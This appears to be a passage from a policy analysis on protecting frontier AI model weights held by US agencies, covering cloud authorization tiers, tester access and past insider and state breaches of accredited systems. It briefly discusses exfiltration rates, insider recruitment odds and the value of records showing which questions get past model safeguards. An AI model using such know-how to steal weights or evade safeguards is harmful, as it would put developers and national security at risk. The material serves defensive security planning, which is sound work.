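OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise received FedRAMP Moderate authorization in April 2026. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9, and agencies could use them a day later under the existing certificate, Nextgov/FCW reported. The speed was useful to agencies, but it also means the certificate provides little information about any particular model.

Anthropic's own API and Claude Enterprise had no FedRAMP certificate, although Anthropic was seeking a Moderate certificate for Claude Enterprise through FedRAMP 20x. Amazon offered Claude at FedRAMP Moderate in its ordinary US regions and at FedRAMP High in GovCloud.

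### Government cloud regions

These are some of the deployments that companies and agencies had announced by late 2026:

| Tier | Models and services |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP Moderate | GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API |
| FedRAMP High | Claude through GovCloud, Vertex AI and Claude for Government; OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure |
| IL5 | Claude through GovCloud; Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok through GenAI.mil |
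| IL6 | OpenAI models through Azure; Claude through Amazon's Secret region |
| Top Secret | OpenAI models through Azure; Claude through Amazon's Top Secret regions |

Claude for Government is Anthropic's product, but it runs on Palantir's platform, and FedRAMP lists it under Palantir's name. To find out who could read the weights, an agency would have to ask about both companies and any cloud company whose machines they use.

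Amazon authorizes each model for GovCloud separately. The first group included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and two of Meta's Llama 3 models, according to Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025). In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business announced FedRAMP High and IL5 authorization for more models, along with the availability of Claude Opus 4.8 (AWS, 2026). An available model may not be authorized, so customers should check Amazon's current list.

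The Defense Department's largest deployment is GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok had all cleared IL5, the department's level for sensitive unclassified data, according to its press releases (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By September, 1.7 million people had used the site, about 500,000 of them heavily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

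Use on that scale is hard to fit within RAND's example of an SL4 output limit, which is about 12.5 billion tokens a year for a 1 TB model. If each of the 500,000 heavy users received 10,000 tokens a day from the same model, they would reach that limit in two and a half days. A department that wanted to serve them all would need a much looser limit, or hardware that could release answers but not weights.

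### Secret and Top Secret clouds

OpenAI's models reached classified networks through Microsoft. DISA authorized Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service at IL6, the level for Secret data, in February 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). The service was also authorized for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud under the intelligence agencies' directive, as DefenseScoop reported when GPT-4o became available there. GPT-5.2 followed in January 2026, in clouds that Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) describes as "air-gapped". Software in such a cloud can't reach OpenAI's ordinary servers, so the weights must be stored inside it.

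More copies of model weights will probably be placed on classified networks. In May 2026, eight companies signed agreements to deploy AI on the Defense Department's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the department added Oracle a few hours after announcing the other seven. The department said the agreements covered IL6 and "IL7", according to DefenseScoop (2026). DISA's public guide stops at IL6, so IL7 presumably refers to networks above Secret. The agreements give the companies access to the networks, but officials still have to authorize each service.

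In September, a senior defence official told a conference that the department would put frontier models on its Secret network, its Top Secret network and the closed systems of Special Access Programs, according to Harper. Each isolated network would need its own copy of the weights and administrators to manage it.

*Our agreement with the Department of War*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, describes the terms of the company's own classified deployment. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) OpenAI keeps control of the safety software around its models, and some of its cleared engineers work with the government. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI set this restriction to prevent use in autonomous weapons, but it should also help protect the weights, because an enemy can capture a device more easily than a data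 centre. The other published terms cover how the department may use the models, and none sets a standard for protecting the weights.

Moving users to another model doesn't delete the old model's weights, so copies can also remain after they are no longer used. After a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Defense Department began to replace Claude on its classified systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of Claude's work there had moved to other models by September 10. But Anthropic still lists Claude as available in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions, which other agencies can use. A developer needs a contract that specifies who must delete each copy, when, and how they will prove it.

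### What officials actually authorized

The government usually grants FedRAMP High or IL5 authorization to the cloud service that hosts a model, though announcements often say that the model "achieved" it. Anthropic explains that "AI models are software components, not cloud services." DISA, for example, authorized the Azure OpenAI service for Secret data, and Microsoft later offered newer models through it.

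An approval can also concern a model's use. Anthropic announced in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) that its models were "approved for use" in FedRAMP High and IL5 work, which meant that agencies could give them data at those levels through Amazon's service. The approval covers the protection of an agency's documents and questions from disclosure, not whether a foreign state could steal Claude's weights.

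The Llama models received the same FedRAMP authorization as Claude, although Meta had already published their weights for anyone to download, so the authorization was not a judgement that the weights were safe from theft. RAND excluded models with published weights from its study because there is no longer any value in securing particular copies.

The hosting service's safeguards give the weights some protection even if the official who authorized the service never considered them. For example, a thief on the internet has no direct route to a model hosted at IL6. How much this helps depends on where the other copies of the weights are kept.

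### What the developers have promised

Several developers publish policies that set out the safeguards a model needs based on its capabilities and risks. RAND cited early versions from Anthropic and OpenAI as a reason for common security levels, since outsiders need to understand how much security a company's measures actually provide.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 was unusually specific about which attackers its ASL-3 security standard covered. The standard, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4, aimed to protect weights from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. It excluded states that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable abilities, and sophisticated insiders. These exclusions cover most of RAND's OC4 category and all of OC5. The measures included two-person authorization and limits on outgoing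 traffic from the systems that hold weights, neither of which NIST's high baseline requires. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels directly, recommending about SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Google DeepMind addressed these recommendations to the whole field, arguing that one company's precautions achieve much less if its rivals don't take them too.

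OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, listed practices for securing highly capable models, such as layered defences and strict access control, without linking them to a level of attacker capability. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell which attacks OpenAI expected to stop.

None of these policies committed a company to SL5. Companies can also revise their policies, so a government that relies on one when it lends or borrows a model should put the relevant security measures in a contract.

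### How government testers get access

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release (OrangeSlices AI, *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It can run these tests in classified environments (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers had often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards (ExecutiveGov).

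Testers can either send questions to a model on the developer's servers or run a copy of the weights themselves. The choice matters a great deal for theft:

| | Remote access | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | With the developer or its cloud company | On the tester's system |
| What a thief gains from the tester | Use of the model until someone closes the account | Permanent possession of the model |
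| Whose defences protect the weights | The developer's | The tester's as well |

A thief with a tester's account could also train an imitation on the model's answers, which is one of the 38 attack methods RAND lists. Copying the weights would give him the model itself. If the developer had removed the safeguards for testing, he wouldn't need to retrain the model to stop it refusing requests.

Public accounts of the CAISI agreements don't show which method CAISI normally uses. Testing on an isolated classified network requires the weights to be on that network, but not necessarily on CAISI's own computers. CAISI could use a copy that Microsoft or another company already runs in a classified cloud.

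The same accounts don't include a baseline for the testers' systems. Under FISMA, an unclassified CAISI system that held frontier weights would almost certainly start from the high baseline, while one that only sent questions to a model and stored the answers might reasonably be rated moderate. A developer should therefore find out which system will hold its model before agreeing to a test.

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, but as a foreign agency it isn't subject to FISMA or the other US rules. Its access to models has also become less certain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that neither company would give the institute new models to test, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month.

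### Models submitted before release

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary process for developers to give the US government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

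The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These are the right subjects, including insider risk, which NIST's ordinary baselines don't fully address. But the order doesn't specify a baseline, classification or RAND level, and "access" could mean either a remote connection or a copy.

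The details were left to a framework that the White House finalized in August. The White House had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It may set strict rules for protecting weights, but the public can't check whether it does.

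The 30-day limit wouldn't provide much protection by itself. A thief could remove a full 1 TB copy in that time at an average of about three megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. If 100 GB is enough, as RAND cautiously estimates, a tenth of that speed would do. A tester's copy could also be especially attractive during those weeks, because the model is at its newest and the fewest people outside the developer have it.

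### Why the least protected copy matters most

RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes exploiting "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", which it groups with badly configured systems and weaker ways of logging in. All of these let an attacker bypass the main defences. The experts RAND consulted disagreed less about this group than about spies, break-ins and leaked signals.

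The argument is simple. Every full copy of the weights gives a thief the same model, so he can choose the easiest one to steal. The model is then no safer than its least protected copy, and a thief who can try several copies has a better chance still. If his chances against the separate copies are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the attempts are independent, his chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

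Suppose a state has a 40% chance of stealing a model from a researcher's machine, 10% from the commercial servers, 10% from a government region and 5% from a Top Secret cloud. These figures are invented, but they show where extra protection would help most:

| Improvement | Chance that the state gets at least one copy |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Top Secret cloud: from 5% to 1% | 52% |
| Researcher's machine: from 40% to 20% | 38% |
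| Researcher's machine: copy deleted | 23% |

The cheapest improvement is also the most effective. Making the weights five times harder to steal from the Top Secret cloud barely lowers the chance that a state obtains them, because it can steal them from another place they are kept.

Real attempts to steal the weights are unlikely to be independent of one another. One software flaw could expose both a classified cloud and the commercial version it was copied from, and one stolen administrator password might open several systems. A failed attempt could also alert the developer and make the next one harder. Neither kind of dependence makes a weakly secured copy much safer.

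The argument applies only to copies that are equally useful to a thief. An encrypted backup is of little use without the key, and last year's model is a poor substitute for this year's. Before release, the newest model might exist only on the training cluster and a tester's system. The tester's system could then be the easiest place to steal it from, even if it is much better protected than the servers that will later run the model for customers.

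### Why a government copy may still need more protection

If an agency trains a model further on classified reports, the new weights may contain some of the reports' contents, and someone who stole the weights could try to extract them by questioning the model. The retrained copy therefore needs as much protection as the reports, even if the original model is stored on a laptop. Anthropic offers separate Claude Gov models for classified work, and the Defense Department uses models tuned for the military, but neither fact shows that these models were trained on classified material.

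An agency could keep its additional training in an adapter, a small separate file that changes how the original model behaves. It could then guard the adapter closely and leave the commercial weights unchanged. But a small file is easier to steal. If the adapter for a 1 TB model were 10 GB, a thief using all of RAND's example allowance at SL4 could take it in 73 days, compared with 20 years for the full weights.

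Test results can be sensitive too. A record of which cyberattacks a model can carry out, or which questions get past its safeguards, would help an attacker who had only an ordinary account. The questions intelligence officers ask may reveal what they know and what they are looking for. All of these records may fit in a few megabytes, so data-transfer limits designed for large weight files would hardly slow a thief.

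Sabotage is another danger. Thiergart warned that states may have growing reasons to tamper with each other's models, perhaps so subtly that nobody notices for some time. To corrupt a military model's advice, an attacker would have to reach the copy the military uses or the supplier of that copy. Tampering with a poorly guarded copy elsewhere would not change the advice.

These are good reasons to keep a government copy in a Secret or Top Secret cloud, but doing so doesn't make the developer's other copies safer. An agency that also wants to keep the underlying model from a foreign state therefore has to ask how the developer protects its training cluster.

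## Whether classified accreditation stops top-priority state operations

The US government has guarded military and intelligence secrets from hostile states for decades. A developer might therefore expect its weights to be safe wherever the government keeps those secrets.

### The argument from existing secrets

The case for treating a TS/SCI system as SL5 rests on five claims:

- The government keeps its most valuable secrets on TS/SCI systems.
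- The most capable states want those secrets enough to mount OC5 operations.
- The government wrote the rules for these systems with those states in mind.
- Most of these operations fail.
- Weights on such a system would be as safe as the secrets are.

If all five claims are true, a TS/SCI system gives weights SL5 protection. The claim that most operations fail does not follow from the other four, because the government can only fix ineffective rules if it notices the thefts. The claim is easy to leave unstated because the government would presumably have changed rules that didn't work.

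The government keeps many of its most valuable secrets on TS/SCI systems, but an agency can protect a particular secret far beyond what the tier requires, and the secret may be safe only because of those extra measures. After an employee stole many of the CIA's hacking tools in 2016, the agency's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the threat to such tools and to zero-days "exceptional". It recommended separating them from other systems and strictly limiting who could use them. Those steps would have been unnecessary if ordinary accreditation had been enough.

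Leading states want Top Secret information, but they don't necessarily use OC5 operations to get it. According to the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a study by outside advisers to the Pentagon, the most capable attackers usually try simpler methods before exposing their best ones. A state doesn't need to attack a Top Secret network for a weapon design it can get from a contractor, and the study reports that the Defense Department and its contractors had already suffered "staggering losses" of weapon design information.

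A Top Secret system can therefore go many years without a theft because nobody has made it a top priority. Suppose a state mounts five OC5 operations a year and picks its targets at random from 1,000 Top Secret systems. A system that any such operation would breach still has a 95% chance of not being targeted in ten years, so ten years without a theft is almost no evidence that it could withstand an OC5 operation. A frontier model's weights, by contrast, might be among the state's five targets every year.

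The rules were written with foreign intelligence services in mind, but the Committee on National Security Systems intended its baselines to provide only minimum protection against advanced persistent threats. The rules' purpose is therefore weak evidence that they work against the most capable states, and the record of actual breaches is a better test.

### What attackers have taken from accredited systems

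RAND did not grade the attackers in these cases. The grades are rough estimates based on public information.

| Case | System | Attacker | Rough grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected flash drive, 2008 | Classified military networks | A foreign intelligence agency | OC3 or OC4 |
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Secret military network | One Army analyst | OC3 |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Top Secret NSA networks | One contractor | OC3 |
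| Vault 7, 2016 | CIA network, certified and accredited | One employee | OC3 |
| Jack Teixeira, 2022–23 | Top Secret network | One member of the Air National Guard | OC3 |
| Exchange Online, 2023 | Commercial email service with FedRAMP authorization | Hackers linked to China | Perhaps OC4 |
| Homeland Security network, 2026 | Sensitive unclassified system | Hackers | Unclear |
| CIA and ODNI system, 2026 | Unclassified system | Hackers | Unclear |
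| Air Force Cloud One, 2026 | Defense Department cloud, apparently only unclassified parts | Hackers | Unclear |

The 2008 infection is the only classified case in which the known attacker was a foreign state. The Defense Science Board described it as a significant compromise that began when someone inserted an infected flash drive. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, later attributed it to a foreign intelligence agency. The case shows that malware can reach a network with no direct internet connection. Getting data out is a separate problem, and the government has not said publicly how much data left, if any.

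In each of the other four classified cases, one person with authorized access took the information. None needed an unknown software flaw or a state's resources to get in. Manning and Snowden had access to far more material than they needed for their work. An Air Force investigation found that members of Teixeira's unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he had no need to see and had not fully reported it.

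### A theft that went unnoticed for a year

We can learn more about accreditation from the loss of the CIA's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks called Vault 7, because part of the agency's own investigation is public. The Justice Department gave Senator Ron Wyden a redacted excerpt after it became evidence in a court case, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

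The CIA had certified and accredited the software development network that held the tools, and the network met all of the agency's requirements at the time. Yet users shared administrator passwords, and the network had no effective controls on copying data to removable storage. Most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, and users had indefinite access to old data.

The network also lacked software to monitor its users, so investigators could say only that the employee had taken between 180 GB and 34 TB. The theft took place in spring 2016, and the CIA learned of it in March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. The agency admitted that if the thief had given them to a foreign state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on its mission systems, which its operational units ran separately from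 its main network.

This is strong evidence against the argument from existing secrets because the system met its requirements, and those requirements did not include the monitoring that might have caught the thief. A theft that succeeded because someone broke a rule would be weaker evidence, since the rule itself might still be good.

The stolen tools also resemble model weights more closely than most classified documents do. A foreign state could use them immediately, and the CIA could not take them back. Its cyber unit had not prepared plans to limit the damage if the tools became public.

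The CIA's account describes its systems in 2017, and agencies have since tightened their monitoring rules, so an accredited network in 2026 may well have closed these particular gaps. But Manning's leak had already led the government to create a national insider threat policy, and the CIA admitted that it had moved too slowly after earlier breaches at other agencies. Teixeira's leak came several years after the CIA's investigation, and each case exposed weaknesses that accreditation had not fixed.

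### Breaches of unclassified systems

Outsiders have broken into unclassified federal systems without an employee's help. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email from the State and Commerce Departments. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated for the government, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it.

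Two years later, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department clouds, including some that held IL5 data. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said it had ended the practice for the department after the report. No theft through this arrangement has become public, but a state would not have needed an OC5 operation to exploit it.

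The breaches reported in 2026 show how hard it can be to notice an intruder:

- Hackers got into a Homeland Security network that government agencies and their foreign and private partners use to share sensitive unclassified information, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say*. The first suspicious activity appeared in mid-to-late May. DiMolfetta (2026), in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*, reported that reviewers had dismissed it twice.
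- In November, the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies found a breach that exposed some of their unclassified information, according to The New York Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026).
- The same month, Reuters reported a breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, which runs scores of applications on services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet (Stone and Satter, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). Staff discovered the intrusion while upgrading the system.

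Early reports on both November breaches said classified systems were unaffected. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a source who said this of the intelligence agencies' systems. *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it was still unclear who had broken in or what they had taken. *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Cloud One breach did not affect mission-critical or classified systems. If so, the affected parts of Cloud One were presumably at IL5 or below.

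These reports give some support to the idea that separating classified networks from the internet makes them harder to attack. The support is limited because early reports can be wrong and officials have reasons not to disclose a classified breach. Stone and Satter could not establish who attacked Cloud One, how far the attackers got or whether they stole anything.

### What the known cases can and can't establish

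RAND grades a lone insider as an OC3 attacker, two levels below a leading state's top-priority operation (OC5). A state can recruit an insider, so an OC5 operation could do whatever Manning or Snowden did. If one employee acting alone has a good chance of copying a weight file, the system is not close to SL5, however well it keeps out foreign hackers.

A few insider thefts don't prove that every Top Secret system is this weak. Suppose a million people have access to Top Secret systems, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of stealing a large collection in a given year. There would be about one such theft a year on average, even though almost everyone was honest or deterred. To measure how well the defences work, you would also need to know how many people tried to steal something and failed.

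The known cases are also a biased sample. People who steal documents to publish them reveal the theft themselves, but a foreign intelligence service hides its access because it is more useful when nobody knows about it. Agencies also tend to keep quiet about attacks they stop, since an announcement could help the attackers work out what went wrong.

The same public record can therefore fit very different levels of security. Suppose foreign states make 100 serious attempts to steal from Top Secret systems. The public would know of five thefts if ten attempts succeeded and half of those thefts became public, or if 50 succeeded and a tenth became public. The defences would have stopped 90% of attempts in the first case and only half in the second.

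The record is therefore good evidence that accreditation alone doesn't guarantee protection even against OC3. It doesn't show how often OC5 operations succeed against Top Secret systems, and a well-run system may be much stronger than the ones in these cases. Officials with access to secret cases may have a better estimate, but the CIA's experience suggests that they too miss some thefts.

### The Defense Science Board's attacker tiers

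Long before RAND published its levels, the Defense Science Board asked whether the military could withstand the most capable attackers. Its task force had 24 members, studied the subject for 18 months and received more than 50 briefings from officials and other experts. It sorted attackers into six tiers, which it described in pairs:

| Tiers | What the attackers can do | What the task force thought of defence |
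|---|---|---|
| I and II | Exploit known vulnerabilities | Well-run defences can stop them |
| III and IV | Discover new vulnerabilities | Fixing known flaws is not enough |
| V and VI | Spend billions of dollars and several years creating vulnerabilities | Full defence is impossible |

The Defense Science Board's Tiers V and VI roughly correspond to OC5. The board thought only a few countries had reached them, including the United States, China and Russia.

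The task force illustrated how attackers can create a vulnerability with a Soviet operation that began in the late 1970s. Soviet intelligence bugged 16 electric typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad, and the bugs transmitted every keystroke. The United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped it off. Good locks and careful staff would not have helped, because the typewriters themselves were compromised. A state could similarly compromise a server or an AI chip before it reached a secure room.

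The task force concluded that the United States could not be confident of defending itself against the most sophisticated cyber attacks with the technology of the time. It wanted to supplement defence with deterrence, the threat of retaliation. It thought most nuclear weapons systems had not been assessed end to end against a Tier V or VI cyber attack. If so, the government had limited evidence about the security of even some of its most important systems.

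This verdict counts heavily against the belief that the government already has SL5, but it does not prove that SL5 is impossible. The task force finished gathering information in August 2012, and both attack and defence have changed a great deal since then. It mainly examined whether weapons and communications would keep working in a war. A military network has to stay in use under attack, whereas the owner of a weight file can shut the system down if something looks wrong. Full defence is also a stricter standard than SL5, which requires only that a system could plausibly stop most OC5 operations.

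Deterrence would probably work less well against theft than against sabotage, because a country is less likely to notice a copied file than a power grid shutdown, and so less likely to find someone to blame and retaliate. The task force wrote that America's adversaries had been "almost never deterred" from infiltrating American systems.

### What the Pentagon's own tests have found

The Pentagon also tests its defences with red teams that imitate foreign hackers during military exercises and other assessments. The 2013 task force reported that small red teams using tools from the internet had disrupted exercises so badly that the organizers typically had to restart them without the cyber attack.

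The office that oversees much of this testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), warned for several years that its red teams were too weak. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, from fiscal year 2019, described a widening gap between the red teams and state attackers, and said this gap could give network owners false confidence. In 2021, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* described the teams as "stretched thin" and called for tests against attackers like the SolarWinds hackers, who had hidden in commercial networks for months. A year later, DOT&E said that years of its assessments supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached the department's networks.

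DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers more than 70 cyber assessments, in which red teams found it harder to get into networks and stay there. Defences may have improved, or the red teams may have fallen behind. DOT&E said the teams needed more resources.

Several findings bear more directly on the theft of weights:

- DOT&E ran nine missions in which teams tried to get into secure facilities. They found weaknesses at several sites that would let an intruder go on to attack the computers inside.
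- A multiyear assessment of Air Force research, which covered unclassified and Secret networks at one complex, found vulnerabilities that exposed data. DOT&E worked with the Air Force to fix them.
- Staff responsible for highly classified or sensitive networks had deficient channels for reporting cyber incidents. An attacker could therefore have more time to copy files after someone first noticed a problem.
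- The department's growing use of shared cloud services let it share data more easily, but it also concentrated the risks to many missions in the same infrastructure.

DOT&E also judged whether individual military systems could survive attack. Of the 12 it assessed in fiscal year 2025, six were survivable, two were partly survivable and four were not. The shortfalls were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems had been survivable, so the latest figure is an improvement. These figures are only indirect evidence about the security of model weights, because they concern whether a system can carry out its mission, not whether a thief can copy a file from it.

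None of these tests comes close to a full OC5 operation. Commanders were wary of simulated attacks that might disrupt their training, and testers could not attack some networks at all. DOT&E has started running longer campaigns, which are much more like what a state would do. Red teams use access gained in one part of the military to attack another, and DOT&E ran six of these campaigns in fiscal year 2025.

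If a small team can reach a file in a few weeks, a leading state almost certainly can too. The state might still succeed if the team can't, so an owner learns more from failing the test than from passing it.

### Whether weights are easier to protect than documents

Someone could still argue that weights would be safe on a Top Secret system because they are much larger than the documents that Manning and Snowden took, and very few people need to read them.

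The CIA estimated that 180 GB is equivalent to about 11.6 million pages in Microsoft Word, so a 1 TB weight file equals more than 64 million pages. A spy who copies one millionth of a document collection that size gets 64 pages, any one of which might identify an informant, while the same fraction of a weight file is 1 MB and almost certainly useless.

Documents are also hard to restrict, because analysts have to read them and intelligence agencies have to share them with each other to avoid missing warnings. A model's users can send it questions and read its answers without having access to the weights. RAND also expected the size of weights to make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent.

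The Vault 7 theft gives this argument some support. The CIA's network held everyday working files and a folder with the final versions of all the tools the unit had developed. The agency judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, partly because its size, several terabytes, made it harder to copy out. But the folder was also better protected than the rest of the network, so size may not have been the main obstacle.

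The same employee may have taken as much as 34 TB from other parts of the network, as much data as 34 copies of a 1 TB model. Under RAND's cautious assumption, a useful copy of such a model could fit in 100 GB, which is less than even the low estimate of 180 GB. A large file is only hard to steal if something limits how quickly people can copy it. The public rules for classified systems don't require such a limit.

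Weights are also more exposed than most documents because a model has to be running to be useful, whereas an agency can encrypt an old report and leave it untouched for years. If a 1 TB model needs 16 chips to run and an agency serves it on 10,000 chips, 625 copies of the weights are in use at once. An attacker who takes control of the servers running any one copy could read the weights unless the agency uses confidential computing.

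Those computers also need maintenance. If the 10,000 chips sit in 1,250 servers and each server needs one repair a year, technicians will average more than three repairs a day. Each repair gives someone a reason to touch the equipment, and some require new parts that a state might have tampered with. Software updates create similar opportunities. An archive of documents of the same size could fit on a few storage devices and need far less maintenance.

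An intelligence agency's users can all work on a classified network, so unlike a commercial developer, it can keep its copy of the model off the internet without losing customers.

Weights are probably easier to protect than documents if the agency designs the system around them, because thousands of people can use the model while almost no one has access to the weights file. If the agency puts the weights on an ordinary network built for sharing documents, it loses much of this advantage and still has to protect every machine that runs the model.

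### One file on two Top Secret networks

Suppose an intelligence agency could put a 1 TB weight file either on a Top Secret network that 5,000 analysts share or in a 30-person enclave built only to run the model. An official could authorize both for TS/SCI, and everyone with access to either would have the same clearance.

| | Shared network | Single-purpose enclave |
|---|---|---|
| People with accounts | 5,000 analysts, plus administrators | 30 staff |
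| Software | Many applications for many purposes | Only what the model needs |
| Connections | Other Top Secret sites | One narrow link for questions and answers |
| Unusual activity | Hard to distinguish from normal work | Easier to notice |

If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of secretly working for a foreign state, that state has a more than 99% chance of having at least one agent among the 5,000 users of the shared network, and about a 3% chance of having one in the enclave. An agency with that many users should therefore plan as if one of them were a spy.

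The spy on the shared network may still be unable to reach the weights, because an analyst's account should only let its user send questions to the model. If the state has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that gets the spy from that account to the weights, its overall chance of reaching them is about 20%. The enclave's staff have much more direct access to the weights, so a single spy there might not need such a flaw. But if two people have to approve every operation on the weights, the state needs two spies among the 30 staff, which has about a 0.04% chance.

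These figures leave out other kinds of attack and depend heavily on the assumptions. A leading state would probably concentrate on recruiting the 30 people who matter most, which could raise each person's chance of being recruited well above 0.1%. But the enclave makes it practical to watch those people closely and protect them, which would be very hard to do for all 5,000 analysts.

On the shared network, a thief could also send the file to another Top Secret site over an approved connection, and this might look like any other large transfer. He could then try to remove the file from whichever building had the weakest security. The enclave's narrow link would make that transfer impractically slow, so he would probably have to carry the file out himself or attack the equipment.

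The analysts could still use the model. If each received 2,000 tokens of answers per working day, the total would be only about 1% of the file in a year. The agency would lose some convenience because analysts couldn't freely connect the model to all their other software, and it would have to pay for a separate system and people to run it.

The 2013 Defense Science Board task force recommended a similar approach for weapons. It thought the military could not afford to protect everything against the most capable attackers, so it proposed isolating a small part of the force. In its example, the Air Force might set aside 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds and never use them for ordinary missions. An agency would lose much of the benefit of isolating its enclave if it later connected the enclave to the shared network for convenience.

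Even the enclave might not withstand an OC5 operation. Judging by RAND's scores, isolation alone would probably not keep the attackers out, so the enclave would also need independent defences against attackers already inside. The developer could not tell from the enclave's TS/SCI authorization whether it had these defences, because the shared network could hold the same authorization. Before handing over its weights, the developer would have to examine the enclave's design and the results of any test attacks on it.
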